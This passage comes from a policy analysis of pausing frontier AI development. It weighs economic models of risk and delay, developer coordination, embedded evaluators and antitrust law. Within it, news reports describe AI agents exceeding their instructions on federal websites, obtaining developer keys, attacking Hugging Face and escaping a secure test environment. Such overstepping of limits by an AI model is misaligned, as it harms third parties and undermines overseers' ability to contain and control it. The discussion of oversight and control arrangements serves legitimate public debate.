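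Society should stop when another year's growth is no longer worth the risk. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The stopping rule is:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

With a risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10. The left side is 6 today and rises as people get richer, because they value life more and extra consumption less. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

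If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption makes them better off by the same amount however rich they already are. The ratio grows with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for the ratio to go from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, over which the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and each doubling of consumption closes half the remaining gap to it. The ratio reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a cumulative extinction risk of 4%.

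At a risk of 2% a year, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

In the other model, society faces the risk once, when it adopts the AI, rather than every year. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
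| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

The middle column is easy to check. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds 1% for deaths, for a total of 2%. Yearly wellbeing has a ceiling of 7, and the gap below it starts at 1 and shrinks as consumption grows. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and total wellbeing is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 325. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the total is 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 342 exceeds 325, which requires the risk of catastrophe to be below 4.9%.

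Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350. Halving the death rate would raise it to 458, because people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100, and the limit on gains from consumption does not apply to gains from longer life. The case for taking large risks with AI therefore depends mostly on medical advances that extend life.

Jones did not model a pause, because in his model the risk stays the same however long society waits, but the same figures can be used to estimate the loss from one. With γ at 2, adopting the AI a year later lowers the total of 342 by about 0.65. The delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work cuts the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, or about 0.7 points if AI would also halve the death rate. A post by Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and corrected code released in August 2025 showed that some pause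 was best for certain parameter values.

We can also estimate L from Jones's numbers. Forty more years of life, each worth six years of consumption, are worth 240 years of consumption. The example value of 1,000 then implies that the delayed AI would have raised everyone's consumption by about a quarter, which is very generous to the critics of a pause. If it would have raised consumption by 5%, L would be nearly 5,000, even without counting future generations.

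### Gradual adoption

In Jones's model, society either uses the AI or doesn't. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how fast a risky technology should spread through an economy. Their model has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that have already switched will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

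In one numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 13% after ten years and 8% after twenty. A sector should switch to AI once the extra output it would gain that year exceeds the product of three numbers: the chance of a disaster that year, the chance of then being unable to switch back (one half), and the long-run loss from being unable to switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the safest sectors should switch first.

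Companies switch earlier than they should because they bear only part of the damage. In the example, a company in the most dangerous sector bears less than half of it. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Putting these values into Acemoglu and Lensman's formulas gives the share of sectors using the new technology:

| Years from start | 2.6% growth: best for society | 2.6% growth: companies' choice | 3.8% growth: best for society | 3.8% growth: companies' choice |
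|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 29% | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 40 | 78% | 100% | 30% | 97% |

The best adoption path takes about 40 years to reach every sector with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster-growing one. Adoption of the better technology is slower because its potential damage also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie so far ahead that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. The result also depends partly on the choice of numbers. People in the model discount the future at 4% a year, so the present value of damage that grows by 3.8% a year hardly falls the further off it is. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

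Acemoglu and Lensman's model covers the use of a technology, whereas a pause would stop developers from building the next one. The model therefore supports restrictions on dangerous uses more directly than a halt to training. They show that a tax on use could keep companies from adopting the technology too quickly if the government set it sector by sector. A uniform tax slows every sector but cannot change which ones adopt the technology first, and the most dangerous sector may be one where companies bear little of the harm. The government could instead temporarily ban the technology in the sectors with the most potential for harm and leave the others free, which would only require knowing which sectors those are.

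The economist Joshua Gans finds that, in many scenarios, holding companies liable after harm occurs works better than restricting them in advance. This is a fair challenge to advance restrictions for harms that a court can remedy, which do not include catastrophes.

### The value of waiting when a mistake is permanent

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay builds on an older idea from environmental economics. People can put off building on a wild valley, but they cannot make it wild again once they have built. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify some restriction on development. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what people learn by delaying an irreversible step. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

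Suppose that releasing a new AI system has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 800. The average is a gain of 10, so a government that had to decide today would allow it. Waiting a year would reduce the possible gain to 95. If research during that year revealed which case was true, the government would get 95 in the good case and avoid the loss in the bad one, for an average of 85.5. If the research revealed nothing and the government went ahead anyway, the average would be 5.5, which is worse than releasing the system today. With no false alarms, a 6% chance of exposing a real danger would be enough to make waiting worthwhile.

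Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That is only partly true of AI. Researchers and outside testers can study existing models during a pause, but some dangers may appear only in models that nobody has trained yet. If developers learn mostly by building, waiting is worth less, and they might learn more from a small, closely monitored advance.

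Delay can also cause irreversible losses. People who die waiting for a treatment do not benefit when it arrives, and a pause that became permanent would prevent everything a better AI could have done. A government can keep the option of pausing without using it yet, and the essay *Radical Optionality* recommends building the capacity to govern AI now for much the same reason. Building that capacity gives up far less than a pause would, and it would raise q if a pause came later.

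### Invented probabilities

All of these calculations depend on probabilities that nobody knows, so a critic can reasonably say that their results are guesses presented as findings. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. Jones's answer changes from 40 years of AI to none when a made-up probability rises from 1% to 2%.

But deciding to carry on also depends on a guess, usually an unstated one. The break-even condition is more useful for working out what each side has to believe. With the example values, a pause meets the condition if a well-used half-year would cut the risk by more than 0.17 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% would only have to believe that the pause would remove about a sixtieth of it, which seems a modest requirement. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should oppose the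 pause however well the government would run it, because even eliminating the risk entirely would cut it by less than 0.17 points.

This reply stops working when L is very large. If a supporter sets L at a million to account for future generations, cutting the risk by less than two in a million is enough to justify a pause, and almost any precaution could be justified the same way. Nobody could tell whether a pause had lowered or raised the risk by such a small amount.

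### Deaths from delayed medicine

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting does much more harm than most supporters of a pause admit. About 170,000 people die every day, or 31 million in half a year, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching such an AI would then raise their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40, which is true whenever the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the risk would have to be below one third.

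Bostrom accepts some delay before launch, because safety work may lower the risk in the meantime. If people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of them die in each year of waiting. When the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety work would remove more than about a tenth of that risk. When the risk is 5%, it would have to remove nearly half. In a fuller version of the model, safety work goes fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system and can study it, so the best plan is often to pause at that point for some months or a few years. Bostrom therefore supports a later pause than most campaigners want, and warns that pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again.

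The calculation counts only people already alive. Bostrom left out future generations deliberately and says in the forum version of the paper that a full judgement would need to include other factors. Average life expectancy also hides how extreme the gamble is, since even a 96% chance that everyone dies would be acceptable by that measure. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and accounting for this risk aversion makes the best delay somewhat longer. Häggström's *Full speed ahead* calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

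A six-month pause in training might delay cures by less than six months. Existing models could keep helping to find drugs, and clinical trials take years whatever the models can do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the clinical trial bottleneck in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and would like to see faster drug testing, which could save lives with or without a pause.

Even on generous assumptions about how much AI would improve medicine, the deaths from delay do not rule out a pause. If the next models would have immediately halved the world's death rate, a half-year pause would lead to about 15 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 500 times as many people. With the example values for leakage and wasted time, the pause would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it could cut the risk of catastrophe by a little over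 half a percentage point. That is about three times the earlier threshold, so the assumption about medicine matters a great deal, but a supporter who puts the total risk at 10% might still accept the pause.

People weighing their own lives will tend to accept more risk than is good for humanity, because they face old age soon and humanity can wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who want to survive should gamble more. This is a reason not to leave the timing to a few company founders, although elected politicians are often old too and may have the same bias.

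### Dangers that a pause could add

Delay can also make a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom lists ways this might happen, including secret development by less careful groups, an exemption that moves AI work into the military, and conflict between countries that accuse each other of cheating. Chips and methods could keep improving while training stopped, so AI capabilities could jump suddenly when it resumed. A pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might help counter, such as engineered diseases.

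The break-even condition uses the risk the pause removes minus any risk it adds. The example pause that passed at Δ = 0.002 lowers the probability of catastrophe by seven in ten thousand after leakage and wasted time. If it also added one in ten thousand, it would only break even, and if it added two, it would fail. Added risk is a more serious problem for a pause than ordinary incompetence, because no increase in L can justify a policy that raises the risk overall.

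Some of these dangers depend on how long the pause lasts. If the largest training runs normally use four times as much computation each year, developers could double the size of their next run at once after a six-month pause, and multiply it by 256 after a four-year pause. A government could make developers scale up in steps after a short pause, but it would have much less control over whether a rival country races ahead.

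### Reducing the damage instead

Kapoor and colleagues want society to put more effort into surviving AI's failures and misuse, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on every developer behaving well. Their view grew partly out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet.

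Resilience lowers L, the loss from a catastrophe. A power company might keep manual controls that work without its software, or a health service might stockpile protective equipment. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% and such measures would reduce the loss by a tenth, they prevent 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 unit of expected harm, in the units used above. The example pause prevents at most 0.70 and costs 0.6. Resilience also protects against models trained abroad, so it has no leakage problem, and people can keep using new models while they prepare.

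If resilience brought L down from 1,000 to 800, the pause that passed at Δ = 0.002 would prevent only 0.56 of harm and would no longer pass. But resilience helps only with catastrophes that people can survive and recover from. Backups and stockpiles would do little against an AI that humans could no longer control, which is what many supporters of a pause fear most. A critic who prefers resilience to a pause is therefore also judging which kind of catastrophe is more likely.

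Spending on resilience has started to grow. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, that sum would be worth spending even if it cut each American's risk of death by slightly less than one in 100,000. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) lists a newer paper on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI.

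The work takes time, though, and companies are adding AI to essential services faster than they are protecting them. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that this is already happening in American critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to treating it as the main defence. Six months would be well used if power companies and hospitals learned to keep working through an AI failure, even if researchers made no progress on controlling the models.

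## Pauses that companies arrange among themselves

A company can stop its own training runs within hours, without a new law or having to explain the technology to officials. If all frontier developers agreed to stop together, governments would not have to make a decision that critics such as Ng think they would get wrong. But the developers would have to resist the temptation to keep training, find a way to check that the others had stopped, and avoid breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

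### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's abandoned promise

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, in July after its models attacked Hugging Face and again in late September. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the second pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on several federal websites. Agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. They had also reposted public material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that agents had again escaped a secure test environment the weekend before the second pause, despite the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack.

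A government would have struggled to act as quickly or to know as well which runs to stop. But OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, saying it would do so "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It was presumably confident when it resumed after the July pause, but it later paused again. It also kept selling products, and within days of the second pause it unveiled a large set of them designed to make AI more persistent and independent, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

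Both pauses followed accidents involving OpenAI's own agents. A company has good reason to stop when its agents break into other people's computers, because it could face lawsuits and lose customers. It has much less reason to stop over a danger that all developers create together.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

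Anthropic's chief executive has since made a looser promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because it depends on what the company believes. Anyone who doubts that companies will restrain themselves can fairly point out that the firmer commitment lasted less than three years, but Kaplan had a serious reason for dropping it.

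### Why each company may continue

Suppose two equally matched developers, A and B, each expect a profit of 10 if they move at the same speed, whether fast or slow. If only one slows down, its profit falls to 4 and its rival's rises to 14. Each developer that continues at full speed also creates a risk of disaster that costs each company 3 on average. The table shows A's result first and B's second.

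| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 1, 11 |
| A continues | 11, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B slows down, A gets 11 by continuing and 10 by slowing down. If B continues, A gets 4 by continuing and 1 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and B is in the same position. They each end up with 4, although they would each have had 10 if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

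The outcome changes if the companies expect to suffer more from a disaster themselves. If the risk lowers their payoff by 5 instead of 3, a company whose rival has slowed down gets 9 by continuing and 10 by slowing down too. But if its rival continues, it gets 0 by continuing and −1 by slowing down. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does.

| Cost of the risk to each company | What each company prefers | What a joint slowdown needs |
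|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | To continue, whatever its rival does | A penalty for continuing |
| Between 4 and 6 | To do the same as its rival | Proof that the rival has slowed down |
| Above 6 | To slow down, whatever its rival does | Nothing |

In June, Anthropic said that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so. A company in the middle row would say this, but a company in the top row might say it too, because the offer requires nothing of the company until everyone else accepts. The table also includes only the harm that the companies suffer. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so companies could be in the top row even if racing was a terrible choice for the world.

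Cooperation is easier because companies make this choice repeatedly. In the first table, a company that breaks an agreement gains 1 for one round and then loses 6 in every later round if its rival stops cooperating. Fear of retaliation could keep both companies slow without any outside penalty, if each can detect cheating and there is a later round. Recursive self-improvement would weaken this deterrent, because a company that cheated once in secret might gain a lead that its rivals could never close.

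A pause is harder to coordinate among more companies, since each new member might cheat, and a company that refuses to join gains when the others slow down. Zuckerberg has said that Meta does not want a coordinated slowdown.

### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes checking compliance through embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. This is the first of three steps. In the other two, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The plan would pace development rather than pause it, and Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

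Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time, which were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, could not have taught researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the objection that a pause is just waiting, but only if companies spend the time on safety.

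The evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. An evaluator with access to the training logs could tell whether a company had started a run it had agreed to postpone, which is the proof companies in the middle row need. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

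Karpf doubts that such evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic's funders pay evaluators similar salaries, the evaluators depend on the company's success. If evaluators earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's employees, they will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing.

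Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks selling mortgage bonds paid them to rate those bonds. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

Experimental evidence suggests that how auditors are paid affects what they report. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI companies could copy part of this by paying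 into a common fund that chose the evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that legislation include a similar system, which would assign evaluators so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one.

A more serious problem is that a company can remove evaluators it has invited. Amodei gives the non-profit evaluator METR as an example. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

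The comparison with banks in the United States also shows that industry funding does not necessarily make oversight ineffective. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets nearly all its funds from fees on those banks. But the agency sets the fees, and a bank cannot cancel them or dismiss an examiner. The agency can also order a bank to stop a practice, fine it and remove its managers, whereas an AI evaluator without government authority can only report what it finds.

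Even that power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. Evaluators without legal powers would probably find it even harder to insist on fixes.

Revocable access could still be enough for companies that want to cooperate and only need reassurance. If several companies were slowing down together and one expelled its evaluators, the others would take that as a sign of cheating and could speed up again. The companies would need to let evaluators announce publicly that they had lost access. This would not restrain a company that was content for the agreement to collapse.

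Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has a broader concern. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he emphasises the need to make AI labs' decisions serve the public interest. Better access for evaluators does not ensure this, because an evaluator can confirm that a company has kept its own commitments even if they were too weak to protect anyone else.

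### How a joint pause could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A court decides whether competitors made an agreement and, if so, which of two tests applies.

A company that pauses on its own has not agreed to anything, so OpenAI's pauses were lawful under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Companies may also watch one another and independently do the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour.

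But companies can make an agreement without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict cheap showings of their films. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and they adopted restrictions. The Supreme Court accepted this as proof of a conspiracy, although nobody had shown that the distributors discussed the request among themselves. A chief executive who publicly invites named rivals to slow down should probably worry about this case.

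Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering justifications. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could look like a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

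An agreement to limit research rather than sales could still draw objections from regulators, who have challenged agreements about development before. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies would be holding back technology they consider dangerous rather than technology that would have protected the public, but a court would still be judging an agreement between rivals to develop something more slowly.

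The rule of reason might not protect a pause either. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by safety tests, since most of the people at risk from AI are not its customers. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on such a pause.

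A company's legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once they have dealt with the danger. Felstead assesses several versions of this scheme.

| Arrangement | Agreement between competitors? | Legal risk |
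|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | No | Low |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Arguably, since one company's failed test stops another's work | Uncertain |
| The companies sign a pact to pause | Yes | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A law orders the companies to pause | No | Largely disappears |

To make a pact credible, companies would have to commit themselves in writing, notify one another, allow inspections and accept consequences for cheating. Those steps would also give prosecutors proof that the pact exists. A vague understanding would be harder to prosecute, but the companies would have little reason to rely on it.

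The last row of the table is awkward for Ng's position. A government order is the legally safest way for rivals to stop at the same time, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Anyone who wants companies to arrange a pause without the government has to explain how they could avoid the risk of years of litigation.

That litigation could be expensive, because people who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses. Suppose a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for 20 million subscribers over six months. Their losses would total $120 million and the damages would be $360 million, and the court could make any one of the companies pay the full amount. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

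### Joint lobbying and the September lawsuit

Antitrust law treats competitors differently when they ask the government to regulate them. In the 1950s a group of railroads campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. In the 1961 *Noerr* case, the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to persuade the government to pass or enforce laws, even if the purpose is to damage competitors. People have a right to petition their government, and officials need to hear from those who know an industry. If a law then restricts competition, the legislature has made that choice and voters can hold it responsible, whereas the public has no such say over a private agreement.

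The protection covers jointly asking for a law, but not a boycott meant to get one passed. In 1983, about 100 lawyers in Washington, DC, who regularly defended poor people at the city's expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se. By the same reasoning, AI companies may jointly ask Congress for a slowdown, but they could be liable if they agreed to stop training until Congress passed one.

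Four subscribers to AI services have accused the leading companies of violating antitrust law. AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they sued in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of everyone who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. The subscribers say the companies coordinated largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They argue that a subscription is worth less if the companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would require.

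The plaintiffs object only to a private agreement, and accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI could escape human control if profit-seeking companies set safety rules privately. The suit therefore combines a consumer's complaint about slower product development with a wish for public control of AI. A law requiring a slowdown would satisfy only the wish for public control.

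An agreement looks difficult to prove on these facts. Four executives praised a proposal in public, which a court could see as ordinary policy debate or as joint lobbying. None of them had promised to delay a particular model, and OpenAI unveiled its new products 11 days after the suit. But the exchange resembles *Interstate Circuit*, since each executive knew the others had received the invitation. If the companies had then slowed down by similar amounts, the plaintiffs' case would be considerably stronger.

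Amodei had anticipated this problem in the September essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Critics suspect that the waiver could become cover for a cartel, and Felstead also opposes any general exemption for AI companies.

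The administration showed little interest. AP reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. Sacks replied instead that companies that wanted to slow down should simply do so. He is right about the law, because a company that slows down alone needs no waiver. But his reply doesn't account for the payoff table, in which slowing down alone is the worst result a company can get.

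A waiver from the administration would give only partial protection, since it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. Congress could protect the companies fully, and it has done something similar for emergencies. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence in antitrust cases if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would serve the purpose. Medical suppliers made such an agreement during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is doubtful that an AI pause would count as national defence, but the law shows that Congress can let competitors cooperate under government supervision.

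### Cooperation that existing law may allow

Replying to Amodei, Altman welcomed federal safety rules but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to get started. This view has a good deal of support if the cooperation stays narrow.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025 without special permission. Companies could also tell one another about accidents, share testing methods, or write common technical standards. None of this requires a company to make or sell less, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, under which the safety benefits would count. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that cooperation on unreleased models is less clearly legal. That is unfortunate, because dangerous capabilities are best found before release.

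Two existing laws may reduce companies' antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It expressly excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would cover joint safety testing but not a pause that followed from a bad result. A 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, and it might cover some research on models that hack.

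Felstead suggests that companies planning to cooperate on safety ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives guidance on how antitrust law applies to a specific plan. The department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chair, voted against the withdrawal. Felstead takes this as a hint that the agency might write new guidelines, though an agency that wants guidelines would not necessarily approve an industry-wide pause.

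The companies therefore have less excuse than they sometimes imply for not sharing accident reports and tests. Their legal worries are much more reasonable when it comes to agreeing on how fast to develop AI. A request for a waiver would be more convincing if it listed only the specific exchanges that lawyers had blocked.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the administration offered the companies a form of cooperation it would support, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding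 and said AI companies should police themselves.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes from the text, which sets out "four layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking other systems.
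2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The text allows that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

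The accord has some value. It got Meta, whose chief executive had opposed a coordinated slowdown, to accept outside evaluators, and it gives journalists and shareholders a list of promises to ask about. Boards may also find it harder to ignore a warning once a committee has formally received it. That could matter at OpenAI. Executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems, according to a New York Times report that Basu mentions.

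But none of the four layers requires a company to slow down or stop. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had argued against Amodei. An auditor who finds that the controls have failed can report this to the board committee, but the company's own directors decide what to do. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. One company could let evaluators watch its training runs while another showed them documents once a year, and both could say they had kept their word.

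A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment at most. Developers that never signed it, including those in China, have not promised anything. The president's signature would not protect the companies from antitrust law if their regular meetings moved from safety standards to the speed of development. In 1940, oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

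Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the companies' acceptance of responsibility as the desired result. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

### What companies can do without public authority

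Private arrangements work best where a company gains from restraint even if its rivals show none. For example, a company can halt a training run after an accident, report what happened and let evaluators in. Some of these practices may spread without any agreement. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says rivals then take more interest in those practices. This seems plausible for a practice like hosting evaluators, which is a small burden compared with the value of a good researcher. It is less plausible for giving up months of progress, because many researchers also want to work for the company with the best model.

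A joint pause only makes sense for each company if the others keep to it. For companies that are sufficiently afraid of a catastrophe, reliable proof that their rivals had stopped could be enough, and embedded evaluators could supply some of that proof. Other companies would need a penalty for breaking the pause. If competitors wrote that penalty into a private contract, the contract would be clear evidence of an agreement to limit output, and it could not bind a company that refused to sign.

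The government's role could be fairly modest. An article in Lawfare proposes self-regulatory organisations under federal supervision, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA. The law requires most brokers to be members.

An AI version could draw on the companies' knowledge while the government supplied the legal force. Officials would have to judge whether a rule was reasonable, which takes less expertise than writing it. But the largest companies could easily dominate the arrangement, since they would provide most of the money and staff. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot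 replace public oversight. In a pause, an industry body might reasonably run the inspections, while a public body decided when development had to stop and when it could resume.

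## What national governments, states and courts can require

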